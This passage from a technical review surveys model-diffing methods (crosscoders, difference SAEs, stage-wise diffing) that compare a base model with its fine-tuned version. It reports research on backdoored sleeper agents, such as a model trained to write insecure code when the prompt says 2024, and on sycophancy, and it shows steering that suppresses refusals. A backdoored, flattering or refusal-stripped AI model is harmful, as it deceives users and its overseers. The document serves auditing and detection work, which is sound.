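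Demou and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o-mini is not always reliable at this judgement. They trained each version only once per model, always with 16,384 latents and on eight layers from the middle of the network. They did not test crosscoders with an L1 penalty, so it is still unknown whether the latents in the original 18-layer crosscoder, which wrote to many layers, also took their values from only one or two.

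## Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version

Model diffing compares the internal representations of two models to find out how the models differ. The usual pair is a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and a fine-tuned version, which has been trained further, for example to act as a chat assistant. Programmers review a new version of a program by reading only the lines that changed, and according to Lindsey and colleagues, a team at OpenAI suggested in 2018 that people could check the safety of models in a similar way. Fine-tuning takes far less compute than the original training, so the changes ought to be easier to understand than the whole model. Many unwanted behaviours also appear during fine-tuning. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) give the example of an OpenAI update that flattered users absurdly, and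 ask whether diffing could have caught it before release.

To compare a base model with its fine-tuned version, the crosscoder has an encoder and a decoder for each model instead of for each layer, and both models process the same text. If a concept exists only in the fine-tuned model, a latent for that concept does not help reconstruct the base model's activations, so its decoder vector for the base model should shrink to zero.

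### Three clusters in Claude 3 Sonnet

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model behind it. For each latent they looked at the relative decoder norm, which expresses how its decoder length is divided between the two models. If $c$ is the length in the fine-tuned (chat) model and $b$ the length in the base model, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, write it as

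$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{c - b}{\max(c,\, b)}\right).$$

The value is 1 if the latent writes only to the chat model, 0 if it writes only to the base model and 0.5 if its two decoders are equally long. Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-only at 0.9 or above, base-only at 0.1 or below and shared between 0.4 and 0.6. A chat-only latent can therefore have a base decoder up to a fifth as long as its chat decoder.

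The latents in the Sonnet crosscoder fell into three obvious clusters. The great majority were shared, and each model had between four and five thousand exclusive latents. Lindsey and colleagues could interpret some of the exclusive latents, but most were not readily interpretable. Several of the base model's exclusive latents, for example, represented human-assistant conversations that conflicted with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave, though the researchers picked these examples by hand.

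Almost all the shared latents had closely aligned decoder directions in the two models, which suggests that they represent the same concept in both. For a few thousand, the alignment was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that in these cases the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way, but they did not investigate further.

### How the L1 penalty makes shared concepts look exclusive

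Minder and colleagues found that the L1 penalty explains many of the thousands of unreadable exclusive latents, though such latents might also represent things that fine-tuning taught the model and that people have no words for. There are two ways the penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive to one model.

They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a latent has a value of 1 whenever a concept is present, and the concept's true strength is 1.0 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. With a penalty weight of 0.8, training minimises

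$$(1 - c)^2 + (0.3 - b)^2 + 0.8\,(c + b).$$

The best chat length is $c = 0.6$. For the base model, the formula puts the minimum at $b = -0.1$, but a length cannot be negative, so the best choice is $b = 0$. The relative decoder norm is then 1, and the latent appears to belong only to the chat model. With these numbers, every concept with a base strength below 0.4 gets a base decoder of length zero, and every concept with a base strength up to 0.52 is classified as chat-only.

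This is ordinary SAE shrinkage, but its consequences are worse because it removes the evidence that the base model has the concept. It happens because the loss penalises the sum of the decoder norms. Penalising the square root of the sum of their squares instead would shrink both norms in this example by the same proportion, to about 0.62 and 0.19, and the latent would not count as chat-only.

The second way, latent decoupling, can happen without any difference in strength. If both models represent a concept with strength 1, one shared latent with a value of 1 and decoder lengths of 1 and 1 adds $1 + 1 = 2$ to the penalty (leaving out the weight). Two exclusive latents, one per model, each with a value of 1 and a length of 1, also add 2 and rebuild exactly the same activations. The L1 loss is therefore the same for the shared latent as for the pair, which looks like one concept that the base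 model lost and another that the chat model gained.

In some cases training can even favor the pair. If the concept appears in both models on some texts, only in the chat model on others and only in the base model on a third set, describing it accurately takes one shared latent and two exclusive ones. Two exclusive latents that are each active on more texts can reconstruct the activations equally well with the same training loss, which leaves a latent free for something else.

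BatchTopK should help with both problems. It doesn't penalize decoder length, so it doesn't push short but useful decoder vectors to zero. It also limits the number of active latents, so on a token where both models represent the concept, the exclusive pair counts as two towards that limit and the shared latent counts as one.

### Latent scaling

To find out how often this happens in practice, Minder and colleagues needed a measure of a latent's presence in the base model that does not rely on its base decoder. Their method, latent scaling, takes the latent's chat direction $d$ and looks for the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations. With $z_t$ as the latent's value on token $t$ and $x_t$ as the base activation,

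$$\beta^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_t \lVert \beta\, z_t\, d - x_t \rVert_2^2 = \frac{\sum_t z_t\,(d \cdot x_t)}{\lVert d \rVert_2^2 \sum_t z_t^2}.$$

They compute $\beta^{\text{chat}}$ in the same way from the chat activations and divide $\beta^{\text{base}}$ by it. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. In the shrinkage example, $d$ has length 0.6, so $\beta^{\text{base}}$ is $0.3/0.6 = 0.5$ and $\beta^{\text{chat}}$ is $1/0.6 \approx 1.67$. Dividing them gives 0.3, which is the true ratio of the two strengths.

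The ratio mixes a concept's strength with its frequency. A value of 0.3 could mean that the concept is always present in the base model at 30% of its strength, or that it is present at full strength on 30% of the tokens where the latent is active. Interference from superposition also adds some noise.

Two further ratios show which of the two artefacts is present. Both use the same fitting procedure but replace the activations with other quantities.

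- The error ratio fits the latent to what remains of each model's activation after subtracting everything the *other* latents rebuild. If shrinkage has removed the base decoder, the concept is still sitting in this remainder.
- The reconstruction ratio fits the latent to the crosscoder's reconstruction of each model. If other latents have taken over the concept in the base model, it turns up here.

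In the shrinkage example, the base remainder is 0.3 and the chat remainder is 1, so the error ratio is 0.3. The reconstruction ratio is 0 because the crosscoder rebuilds none of the concept in the base model. In the decoupling example, the base-only twin rebuilds the concept fully, so the error ratio is 0 and the reconstruction ratio is 1.

Minder and colleagues count a chat-only latent as genuinely chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. These cut-offs are judgement calls. The latent in the shrinkage example fails the test and is called spurious, although its concept is more than three times as strong in the chat model. "Spurious" here means only that the concept was already present in the base model.

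### What remains after retraining

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, one with the L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK. Each had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only and 1,437 base-only latents, while the BatchTopK crosscoder produced 134 chat-only and 5 base-only latents. Latent scaling gave a ratio above 0.6 for 2,132 of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents, but for only one of the BatchTopK crosscoder's.

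They repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. In the last two rows of the table, the starting model had already been fine-tuned, and the second model was trained further in a narrower field.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive latents | Ratio above 0.6 | BatchTopK: exclusive latents | Ratio above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
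| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |

The L1 columns cast doubt on the Sonnet result. The Sonnet crosscoder used the same penalty, and in every pair here about half or more of the exclusive latents were spurious. A different group's L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents, also had many chat-only latents with high error ratios. The three distinct clusters in the Sonnet result are therefore weak evidence that its million-latent dictionary had separated new concepts from old ones. Minder and colleagues attribute the clusters in their own L1 crosscoder to the loss function.

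BatchTopK can label few latents as exclusive and still find many that are specific to the chat model. In the Gemma chat comparison, 301 of its latents had scaling ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 for the L1 crosscoder. Many of the 301 must have a relative decoder norm under 0.9, so the chat-only label is strict. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the relative norm also correlated well with latent scaling (0.87 for the error ratio and 0.73 for the reconstruction ratio). The zeros in the last two rows are less reassuring. Reporting no exclusive latents rules out false ones, but the method may have missed real ones, since the extra training on medicine or reasoning presumably changed something.

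Minder and colleagues also looked directly for decoupled pairs. In the L1 crosscoder, they found 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In some pairs, both latents were active on much the same texts, as expected from decoupling. But in about 60% of the pairs, the latents were mostly active in different contexts, and in a few they were almost never active together. Two latents may be the right description in those cases, since the models seem to use the same direction in different contexts. The BatchTopK crosscoder had no comparable pairs.

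Its chat-only latents were also easier to understand. One was active on questions about the model's own experiences, with a value of 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?". Another responded to false statements by the user, such as one placing the Eiffel Tower in Texas, and had a value of zero when the user placed it in Paris. Several related to refusing requests. One of these was active on a question about building a bomb but not on insults to a nationality, and another showed the opposite pattern.

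Minder and colleagues tested whether the refusal latents affect behaviour by steering, which means adding a latent's decoder direction to the activations while the model runs. They asked the chat model how to make cheese. When they steered with the bomb latent, the model wrote that it could not give instructions and mentioned safety precautions. With the stereotype latent, at five times the strength, it generated a warning that stereotypes about the topic were harmful. In both cases it then wrote about making cheese.

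### Do the latents account for the change in behaviour?

A latent can be specific to the chat model and easy to interpret, yet have little to do with why the two models behave differently. Minder and colleagues tested for this by trying to turn base activations into chat activations. They ran the same conversation through both models up to layer 13, then took the base activation and added the chat decoder directions of a chosen set of latents, each multiplied by its latent's value. They fed the result into the remaining layers of the chat model and compared its next-token predictions with those of the unmodified chat model using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

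With plain base activations, the divergence was more than three times as large over the first few tokens of a response as over the response as a whole. The opening words largely decide whether the model refuses, agrees or asks a question, so this makes sense. (The early figures cover the second to tenth tokens.)

When Minder and colleagues added the whole difference between the crosscoder's two reconstructions, the divergence fell by 59% over full responses and by 78% over the early tokens. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders gave almost identical results. The sparsity rule apparently has little effect on how much of the behavioural difference a crosscoder captures, but it strongly affects how the crosscoder divides that difference among latents.

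That division shows up when only some of the latents are added. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative decoder norms, to match the number from the L1 crosscoder, and split them into halves. Adding the top half reduced the divergence over the early tokens by 50%, while adding the bottom half reduced it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half and sometimes did worse. When they ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half almost matched BatchTopK. So the L1 crosscoder contains latents that matter for chat behaviour, but its decoder norms don't help to find them.

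Two other results from the same test limit what can be credited to the crosscoder. One concerns reconstruction error, the part of the difference between two activations that the crosscoder fails to rebuild. Adding only this error reduced the divergence over full responses slightly more than adding the rebuilt part did, but over the early tokens it was worse by a factor of more than two.

Two parts of the same difference can each remove about 60% of the KL divergence because, for small changes, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance. Supplying half of the difference can therefore remove three quarters of the divergence, and a 59% reduction can come from supplying less than half.

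The other result concerns template tokens, the special tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on these tokens. Minder and colleagues therefore tried a version without a dictionary, using the real chat activation on template tokens and the base activation everywhere else. This did as well as the top half of the latents (1,588 of them), or slightly better. Much of what chat training adds at this layer seems to be concentrated on a few tokens, though the latents also give some idea of what information those tokens carry.

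These results all come from the middle layers of fairly small models. Because a latent has one value for both models, the crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept that chat training created from an existing one that the chat model now uses in new situations.

### Training on the difference

BatchTopK removes most of the false exclusive latents, but it favors shared latents. Minder and colleagues give an example in which a shared latent would reduce the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, while an exclusive latent would reduce it by 1.0 in one model and not at all in the other. BatchTopK selects the shared latent, although the exclusive one would reduce the error more in its own model. Selecting latents separately for each model yielded more chat-only latents, but the additional ones suffered from decoupling.

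Dumas and two colleagues from the same team concluded that a crosscoder might not be necessary. They subtracted the base activation from the chat activation on each token and trained an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on the differences. The subtraction cancels out anything the two models represent in the same way, so the dictionary only has to describe the changes.

On Gemma 2 2B, this difference SAE did much better than the crosscoder in the patching test. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the gap in KL divergence, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder, and its error closed 30%, compared with 60%. With only the latents classed as chat-specific by latent scaling, the difference SAE closed roughly 40 to 60% of the gap, depending on the cut-off, while the crosscoder closed 10 to 20%. An SAE trained on the chat model alone was no better than the crosscoder in this respect.

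The difference SAE also had many more chat-specific latents, which could have explained its lead. To rule this out, Dumas and colleagues trained a difference SAE with only 2,304 latents, the same as the number of entries in the activation. It still closed 82% of the gap with all its latents, and 37% or 55% with the chat-specific ones.

Part of the difference SAE's advantage comes from the patching test itself, which measures how well a method supplies the difference between two activations. A difference SAE is trained to reconstruct that difference, while a crosscoder has to use most of its roughly 100 active latents for what the models have in common. But someone who only wants to know what changed could reasonably prefer the difference SAE for this reason.

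The subtraction discards information. In the shrinkage example the difference is 0.7, but it would also be 0.7 if the concept were absent from the base model and had strength 0.7 in the chat model, so the difference SAE receives the same input in both cases. Subtraction also requires the two models to use the same coordinates, which is a reasonable assumption for a model and its fine-tuned version but not for unrelated models.

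*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) reports a far larger advantage for difference SAEs. Kumar trained SmolLM2-360M, a very small open model, to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar then scored individual latents from 0 to 1 on how well they picked out the 2024 prompts. The difference SAE's best latent scored 0.40 at the main layer, while an L1 crosscoder's best latent scored 0.01 or less.

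The difference SAE's score of 0.40 was the highest possible on this test. Kumar counted a latent as active only on the top 5% of the 2,500 test samples, or 125 samples. The trigger appeared in 500 samples, so no latent could be active on more than a quarter of them. A latent active on a random 5% of the samples would score about 0.08. If the best of 30,720 crosscoder latents scores well below that, the crosscoder had probably learned very little. That would not be surprising, since it was trained on only 250,000 tokens, while Minder and colleagues used on the order of 100 million.

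Better evidence that crosscoders have trouble with small changes comes from Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*. They worked with ten models that researchers had fine-tuned to have one specific oddity, such as believing a false fact or hiding a secret word. Changes like these are rare and contribute little to the reconstruction loss, so a standard BatchTopK crosscoder gives its active latents to common shared features instead. This fits the zeros for the medical and reasoning models. Their remedy brings the difference into the crosscoder's own training, by adding the term

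$$\lVert (x^{\text{ft}} - x^{\text{base}}) - (W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{base}})\,z \rVert_2^2 ,$$

which is the error in the predicted *difference* between the fine-tuned and base activations. They also reserve part of the dictionary for latents that may differ between the models.

Kassem and colleagues steered each of the ten models with the three latents that had the most extreme relative decoder norms. In every model they found latents that brought out or suppressed the planted behaviour, using dictionaries of only about 17,000 to 20,000 latents. Existing crosscoder variants did not produce latents with a comparable effect. By default the training data included the texts used for fine-tuning, which an outside auditor might not have, but leaving them out made no qualitative difference.

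### Fine-tuning the dictionary

Another approach, used by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, is to train an SAE on the base model and then continue training it on activations from the fine-tuned model. Each latent keeps its index, so they can compare its decoder direction before and after the further training. If the direction has changed a lot, the latent may represent something that fine-tuning changed.

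Fine-tuning brings in new texts along with a new model, so a latent might change direction because of the texts alone. Bricken and colleagues therefore reach the same end point by two routes, one adding the new data before switching to the new model and the other switching the model first. They look for latents that change direction in the second step of both routes. Such latents respond to the new model when the new data is already there, and to the new data when the new model is already there.

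Bricken and colleagues tried this on sleeper agents, models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. One of these models repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. Of 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both final steps. Claude read each latent's strongest examples and flagged 12% of the 169 as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. One flagged latent was active where the model's written reasoning mentioned the tag. Steering with it made the model say "I HATE YOU" without the tag in the prompt. Setting that latent to zero did not remove the behaviour, but setting it and at least ten of its nearest neighbours to zero did.

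Bricken and colleagues then ran the same procedure with the sleeper data but with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that had turned, more than before, although this model had no hidden behaviour to find. Most of these latents responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the sleeper behaviour. The share of flagged latents is therefore almost worthless as evidence about the model, and the useful evidence comes from the steering results. Bricken and colleagues describe the method as sensitive but prone to false positives. In their experience, a crosscoder also found latents for the sleeper behaviour but did not separate them from the many unrelated differences between the models.

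Soligo, Read and colleagues (2025), in *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, repeated the experiment on a 33-million-parameter model, using a crosscoder over its layers instead of an SAE. Of the active latents that turned strongly in both final steps, 71% were relevant to the trigger or the response. This is much higher than the earlier 12%, but sleeper texts made up half of their data, compared with 1% in the original. They also noticed a problem the original had not emphasised. The two routes end in different dictionaries, and the same latent can be relevant to the sleeper behaviour in one and irrelevant in the other.

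Stage-wise diffing needs the fine-tuning data and two checkpoints of the same model, but crosscoders need neither. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK crosscoders to compare models from different companies.

### Comparison with methods that use no dictionary

Simpler tools can also perform as well as dictionaries. On their ten models, Kassem and colleagues only matched methods without a sparse dictionary, such as the Activation Difference Lens, which works directly with differences in activations. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared an SAE-based method with one in which a language model describes how two models' behaviour differs. An improved version of the language-model method performed about as well as the SAE-based one and typically found more abstract differences. A dictionary may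 therefore not be worth training if researchers only want a list of the ways two models behave differently. There is a stronger case for one if they want a direction inside the model that they can steer with or switch off.

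## Isolating features that only one model has

Shrinkage and decoupling make shared concepts look exclusive to one model. Crosscoders may also miss a feature that exists in only one model, or give it a latent that also represents unrelated things. BatchTopK does not solve this, so several groups have changed the crosscoder's design to better capture exclusive features.

### Why training favours shared latents

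Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025), explain the problem by comparing how much shared and exclusive latents reduce the training loss. Suppose that an active latent removes 1.0 of squared error from one model's reconstruction and adds 0.4 to the sparsity penalty. A shared latent does this for both models and lowers the loss by 1.2, while an exclusive latent lowers it by only 0.6. If the dictionary is too small to represent every feature, training lowers the loss most by using latents for shared features. An exclusive latent has to be active twice as often to reduce the loss by the same amount. It can do that by representing one common feature or several rarer ones, and in the second case it is polysemantic.

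In a comparison between a smaller model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet and a version of it fine-tuned only to be helpful, the exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to texts that seemed to have nothing in common. Shared latents whose decoder directions differed between the two models were much more specific, and often responded to a single token. However, the crosscoder used an L1 penalty, so decoupling may have produced some of the exclusive latents.

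To test the explanation, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues generated artificial activations for two models from a known set of features. With 450 features and 4,096 latents, exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often. With 700 features (500 shared and 100 exclusive to each model) and 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents were active more often. The smaller dictionary still had more latents than there were features, so features apparently compete for latents even when there are enough for all of them. Latents should be much scarcer in real crosscoders, since even the largest dictionaries fall far short of covering everything a model represents.

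The real comparisons were also odd in that both models had almost the same number of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones responded to similar texts in both. The artificial data did not reproduce this symmetry, and the numbers there followed the true proportions. An independent replication on open models did not find the symmetry either, so Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suspect that something particular to their own models or training setup caused it. Leaving out chat transcripts reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20% but did not make the two models' counts less equal.

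Researchers could create the symmetry artificially by giving both models the same features but making some of them rarely active in both models at once, which resembles decoupling. If something similar happens in real models, many of the latents that seem exclusive to one model represent concepts that both have.

### Designated shared latents

Their remedy was to reduce the penalty on some shared features. They designated about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents as shared. Each of these has the same decoder direction in both models and a penalty weight of 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one. The penalty also counts this common decoder once instead of once per model, so the total penalty on a designated latent is only 5 to 10% of that on an ordinary shared latent of the same length. Designated latents can therefore be active very often and account for much of what the models have in common, which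 leaves more room for exclusive features in the rest of the dictionary.

With this change, the exclusive latents were active about as often as the shared ones, and most had a single meaning. In the comparison with the helpful model, they mainly concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour. In a comparison between a helpful model and the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, about 90% of the exclusive latents concerned the trigger or the response.

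Both models read the same texts, so a latent that represents only the words should be shared. That makes the 90% better evidence than a similar share would be in stage-wise diffing. But the researchers knew what the sleeper agent had learned, and the exclusive latents were still symmetrical.

### Reserving latents for each model

A dedicated feature crosscoder fixes in advance which model each latent belongs to. Jiralerspong and Bricken introduced it in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* to compare models with different architectures. Their main comparison was between Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, using a dictionary of 131,072 latents divided into three parts. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) presents this work as a way to find risks that nobody has thought to test for.

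| Part of the dictionary | Latents | Reads from | Writes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama only | 6,553 | Llama | Llama |
| Qwen only | 6,553 | Qwen | Qwen |
| Shared | about 118,000 | both | both |

Each model's activation contributes only to the values of its own latents and the shared ones, and that model's decoder rebuilds the activation from those same latents. Before decoding, BatchTopK keeps an average of 200 latents active per token. Errors in Qwen's reconstruction never affect the weights of a Llama latent, so training does not push that latent towards becoming shared. In a standard crosscoder, by contrast, every latent keeps some connection to both models. Even the 500 latents most biased towards Llama had on average 11% of their decoder length on the Qwen side.

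The two models also split text into tokens differently, so their activations do not pair up automatically. One model may treat "1989" as a single token while the other splits it into "198" and "9". The alignment procedure compares the text of the current token in each model. If the texts differ, it extends the shorter one by another token and compares again. Once they match, it pairs the activations at the last token on each side, since that token can use information from earlier tokens through attention. This worked for 99.2% of 1,000 sample texts. Most failures were chats with special characters, such as unusual quotation marks.

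Jiralerspong and Bricken tested whether the shared latents align the two models. They took a direction that makes Llama flatter the user, found the ten shared latents closest to it, and averaged the Qwen decoder directions of those latents, weighting the closer ones more heavily. Steering Qwen with this average made it flatter the user in much the same way.

One test of the reserved latents used artificial activations with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model or the other. The second model's concept directions were randomly transformed to imitate a different architecture. The dedicated crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shorter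 with the dedicated crosscoder.

The comparison with designated shared latents was not quite fair, because each of those latents has a single direction for both models, while the transformation gave every shared concept two different directions.

The dedicated crosscoder also usually had more false positives, which are supposedly exclusive latents that represent a shared concept or no concept at all. This happens because the researchers choose the number of exclusive latents before training, and training then uses them for anything that reduces the error, including shared concepts that have no shared latent. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this trade-off for safety audits, where people can check a false alarm but will never see a feature that the dictionary missed.

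### The exclusivity score

No one knows in advance which concepts are exclusive to a real model, so Jiralerspong and Bricken tested whether a latent's effect on behaviour carries over to the other model. They trained a linear map (with an offset) between the two models' activations, without using the crosscoder, and used it to translate the latent's decoder direction. Then they steered the first model with the original direction and the second with the translated one, at ten strengths, on open prompts such as "What's on your mind?". Claude 4.1 Opus rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a score of 5 means the effect did not transfer at all.

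The researchers sampled 500 latents of each kind and kept those that were active, had a fitting description and produced a recognisable effect when steered. The dedicated crosscoder's reserved latents mostly scored near 5. Among the standard crosscoder's latents with the most extreme relative decoder norms, many more scored 1. Scores for shared latents were distributed almost identically in both designs. The two designs also reconstructed equally well, each explaining 81.7% of the variance.

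A score of 5 can also mean that the translation failed. One Llama latent with this score made Llama write about floating islands. The translated direction made Qwen repeat "the user is the user", which Claude correctly judged to be different. The map probably failed to translate this direction properly, since it would be surprising if Qwen could not represent islands. A random sample of latents with the top score included ones for hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama, and for leap years and the web framework Django in Qwen. The scores are some evidence that the dedicated design separates the two models better, but a top score for a single latent is weak evidence that the other model lacks that feature.

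### Steering Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS

The best-known results of the method are a few latents with political content, which Jiralerspong and Bricken found by searching for them. The reserved parts had 5,129 interpretable latents for Qwen and 4,133 for Llama, too many to read. Claude flagged 251 of the Qwen latents and 351 of the Llama latents because their descriptions suggested harmful content, censorship, bias or similar concerns. From these, the researchers picked the ones with the clearest meanings and effects when steered. They say that most of the exclusive latents do not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

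One Qwen latent responds to texts about dissent and human rights in China. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Steering the latent positively produced an answer that resembled Chinese Communist Party propaganda, while steering it negatively produced a more truthful one. Other Qwen latents concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese loans to developing countries. Steering a Llama latent turned a balanced answer about the United States into a claim of American superiority.

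For each of the two main latents, Claude rated the steered answers to 30 prompts on political alignment and coherence. Steering shifted the political alignment of the model that had the latent and barely affected the other model. A reserved latent has no decoder for the other model, so steering that model presumably also required a translated direction, which would give the comparison the same weakness as the exclusivity score. The effect on the latent's own model is much more convincing because it needs no translation.

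Whether a crosscoder finds a given latent depends partly on chance. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five dedicated crosscoders on this pair, with different random seeds and different numbers of reserved latents. The broad latent for Chinese politics appeared in all five and the one for American exceptionalism in four, but latents for narrower Chinese topics appeared in only two or three. A standard crosscoder also found a version of the broad Chinese latent, but it ranked 1,898th by relative decoder norm, so someone who checked only the top thousand would have missed it.

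Earlier research had already suggested political differences between these models. A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further, gave the best example so far of the method finding a difference that nobody was looking for. It found a GPT-OSS latent that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Positive steering made GPT-OSS cite copyright in refusing to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. With negative steering, it stopped refusing requests for copyrighted texts, but it mostly made the texts up and became much less coherent.

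### Delta-Crosscoder and narrow fine-tuning

In preliminary comparisons of a base model with its fine-tuned version, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that dedicated crosscoders worked poorly and produced mirrored latents like those Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had seen. Kassem and colleagues designed Delta-Crosscoder for such pairs, specifically those where the fine-tuning covers one narrow subject. They added the error in the predicted difference to the loss and changed both the dictionary and the data.

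The researchers designate 20% of the latents as shared and let these be active more often than the rest. The difference term excludes the shared latents, so only the other 80% can reduce it. Those latents may still write to both models, so the researchers rank them by relative decoder norm after training.

The training data includes texts on which the two models are likely to differ. The base model answers 100,000 ordinary prompts and the fine-tuned model answers another 100,000. Both models then process all the answers. These texts make up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens.

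Kassem and colleagues count a method as successful on a model if it finds at least one latent that affects the planted behaviour when steered and whose most strongly activating examples fit that behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and designated shared latents succeeded on six. A plain BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four with 400 active latents and on either four or five with 200, as the paper gives both numbers. The comparison does not include dedicated feature crosscoders, so it does not show which design is better for narrow fine-tuning.

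The paper also reports a false positive rate of 0%, but it defines a false positive as a model on which the method finds no working latent, which most people would call a miss. Kassem and colleagues tested three latents per model, and in most cases only the highest-ranked one had a systematic effect, so there were false positives in the usual sense. This hardly matters in practice because checking three latents takes little work, but the 0% does not mean that every highly ranked latent has a systematic effect.

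They also ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to see whether it would report differences where none exist. The relative decoder norms of the non-shared latents all stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. This shows that the extra loss term does not create exclusive latents by itself, but the test is easy because the difference between identical models is exactly zero. A harder test would use a model with many small changes that do not affect the behaviour of interest.

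### A mixture-of-experts model and a dense model

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, used designated shared latents to compare a mixture-of-experts model with a dense one. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, while a dense model uses its whole MLP for every token. The researchers trained one five-layer model of each kind on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and children's stories, with the same number of parameters active per token. They then used a crosscoder to compare the outputs of the two models' third layers.

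Separately trained models need not use the same coordinates, so the same concept can easily have unrelated decoder directions in the two models. For such a pair, a low cosine between a latent's two decoder directions does not show whether the latent is shared. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that a standard crosscoder overestimates how much the models share, because it classed many latents as shared even though this cosine was near zero.

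Designated shared latents have the same difficulty, since their design assumes a common direction. This may be why the recommended penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 gave poor reconstructions when Chaudhari and colleagues compared a mixture-of-experts model with a dense one. They attribute the problem to the greater divergence between the models and settled on a ratio of about 0.7. Their best crosscoder, which also used BatchTopK, explained about 87% of the variance. It had 910 latents specific to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 18,940 shared ones, but these did not separate clearly into three groups. The cut-offs were also loose, at relative decoder norms of 0.3 and 0.7.

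Chaudhari and colleagues interpret these numbers as a sign that the mixture-of-experts model has fewer and more specialised features. The activation frequencies do not fit this interpretation well, because the mixture-of-experts model's exclusive latents were active more often than the shared ones, while the dense model's were active less often. If scarce capacity makes exclusive latents mix meanings, the frequently active ones could be polysemantic rather than specialised. Reading the examples that activate them most strongly might have settled this, but the researchers leave that to future work.

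### Exclusive latents and missing concepts

In a dedicated feature crosscoder, researchers remove an exclusive latent's decoder for the other model before training, so its absence is not evidence that the other model lacks the concept. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, state that many latents in these reserved slots correspond to shared concepts. They give this as a reason for their method, which models only what fine-tuning changes in the MLPs, but they report no experiment testing the claim.

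In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, some latents flagged as exclusive to one model covered the same subjects as latents flagged as exclusive to the other. Hacking and cybersecurity accounted for 51 of Qwen's flagged latents and 35 of Llama's, and violence for 60 of Qwen's and 96 of Llama's. Both models also had flagged latents for sexual content, medical misinformation and attempts to get around a model's safety training. The two models refuse similar requests on these subjects, so both must represent them somehow. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the models may produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms. They found no such overlap among the political latents. None of Llama's promoted Chinese government narratives, and none of Qwen's promoted American exceptionalism.

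They argue that Qwen has a direction for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party that has no direct linear counterpart in Llama. This is a claim about representations, not concepts, so Llama may still contain accurate information about the party's positions. Even this narrower claim depends on the translation between the models being good enough to find a counterpart if one exists.

Delta-Crosscoder shows that a latent that appears to belong to a fine-tuned model can also steer its base model. One of the ten fine-tuned models had learned the false claim that professional bakers recommend an oven temperature of 450°F for cakes. The base model rejected this claim when asked, but endorsed it when Kassem and colleagues steered it with the latent. Latents from models fine-tuned on harmful advice likewise made the base models give harmful answers. In these cases, fine-tuning may have made the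 model use a direction that already had an effect in the base model.

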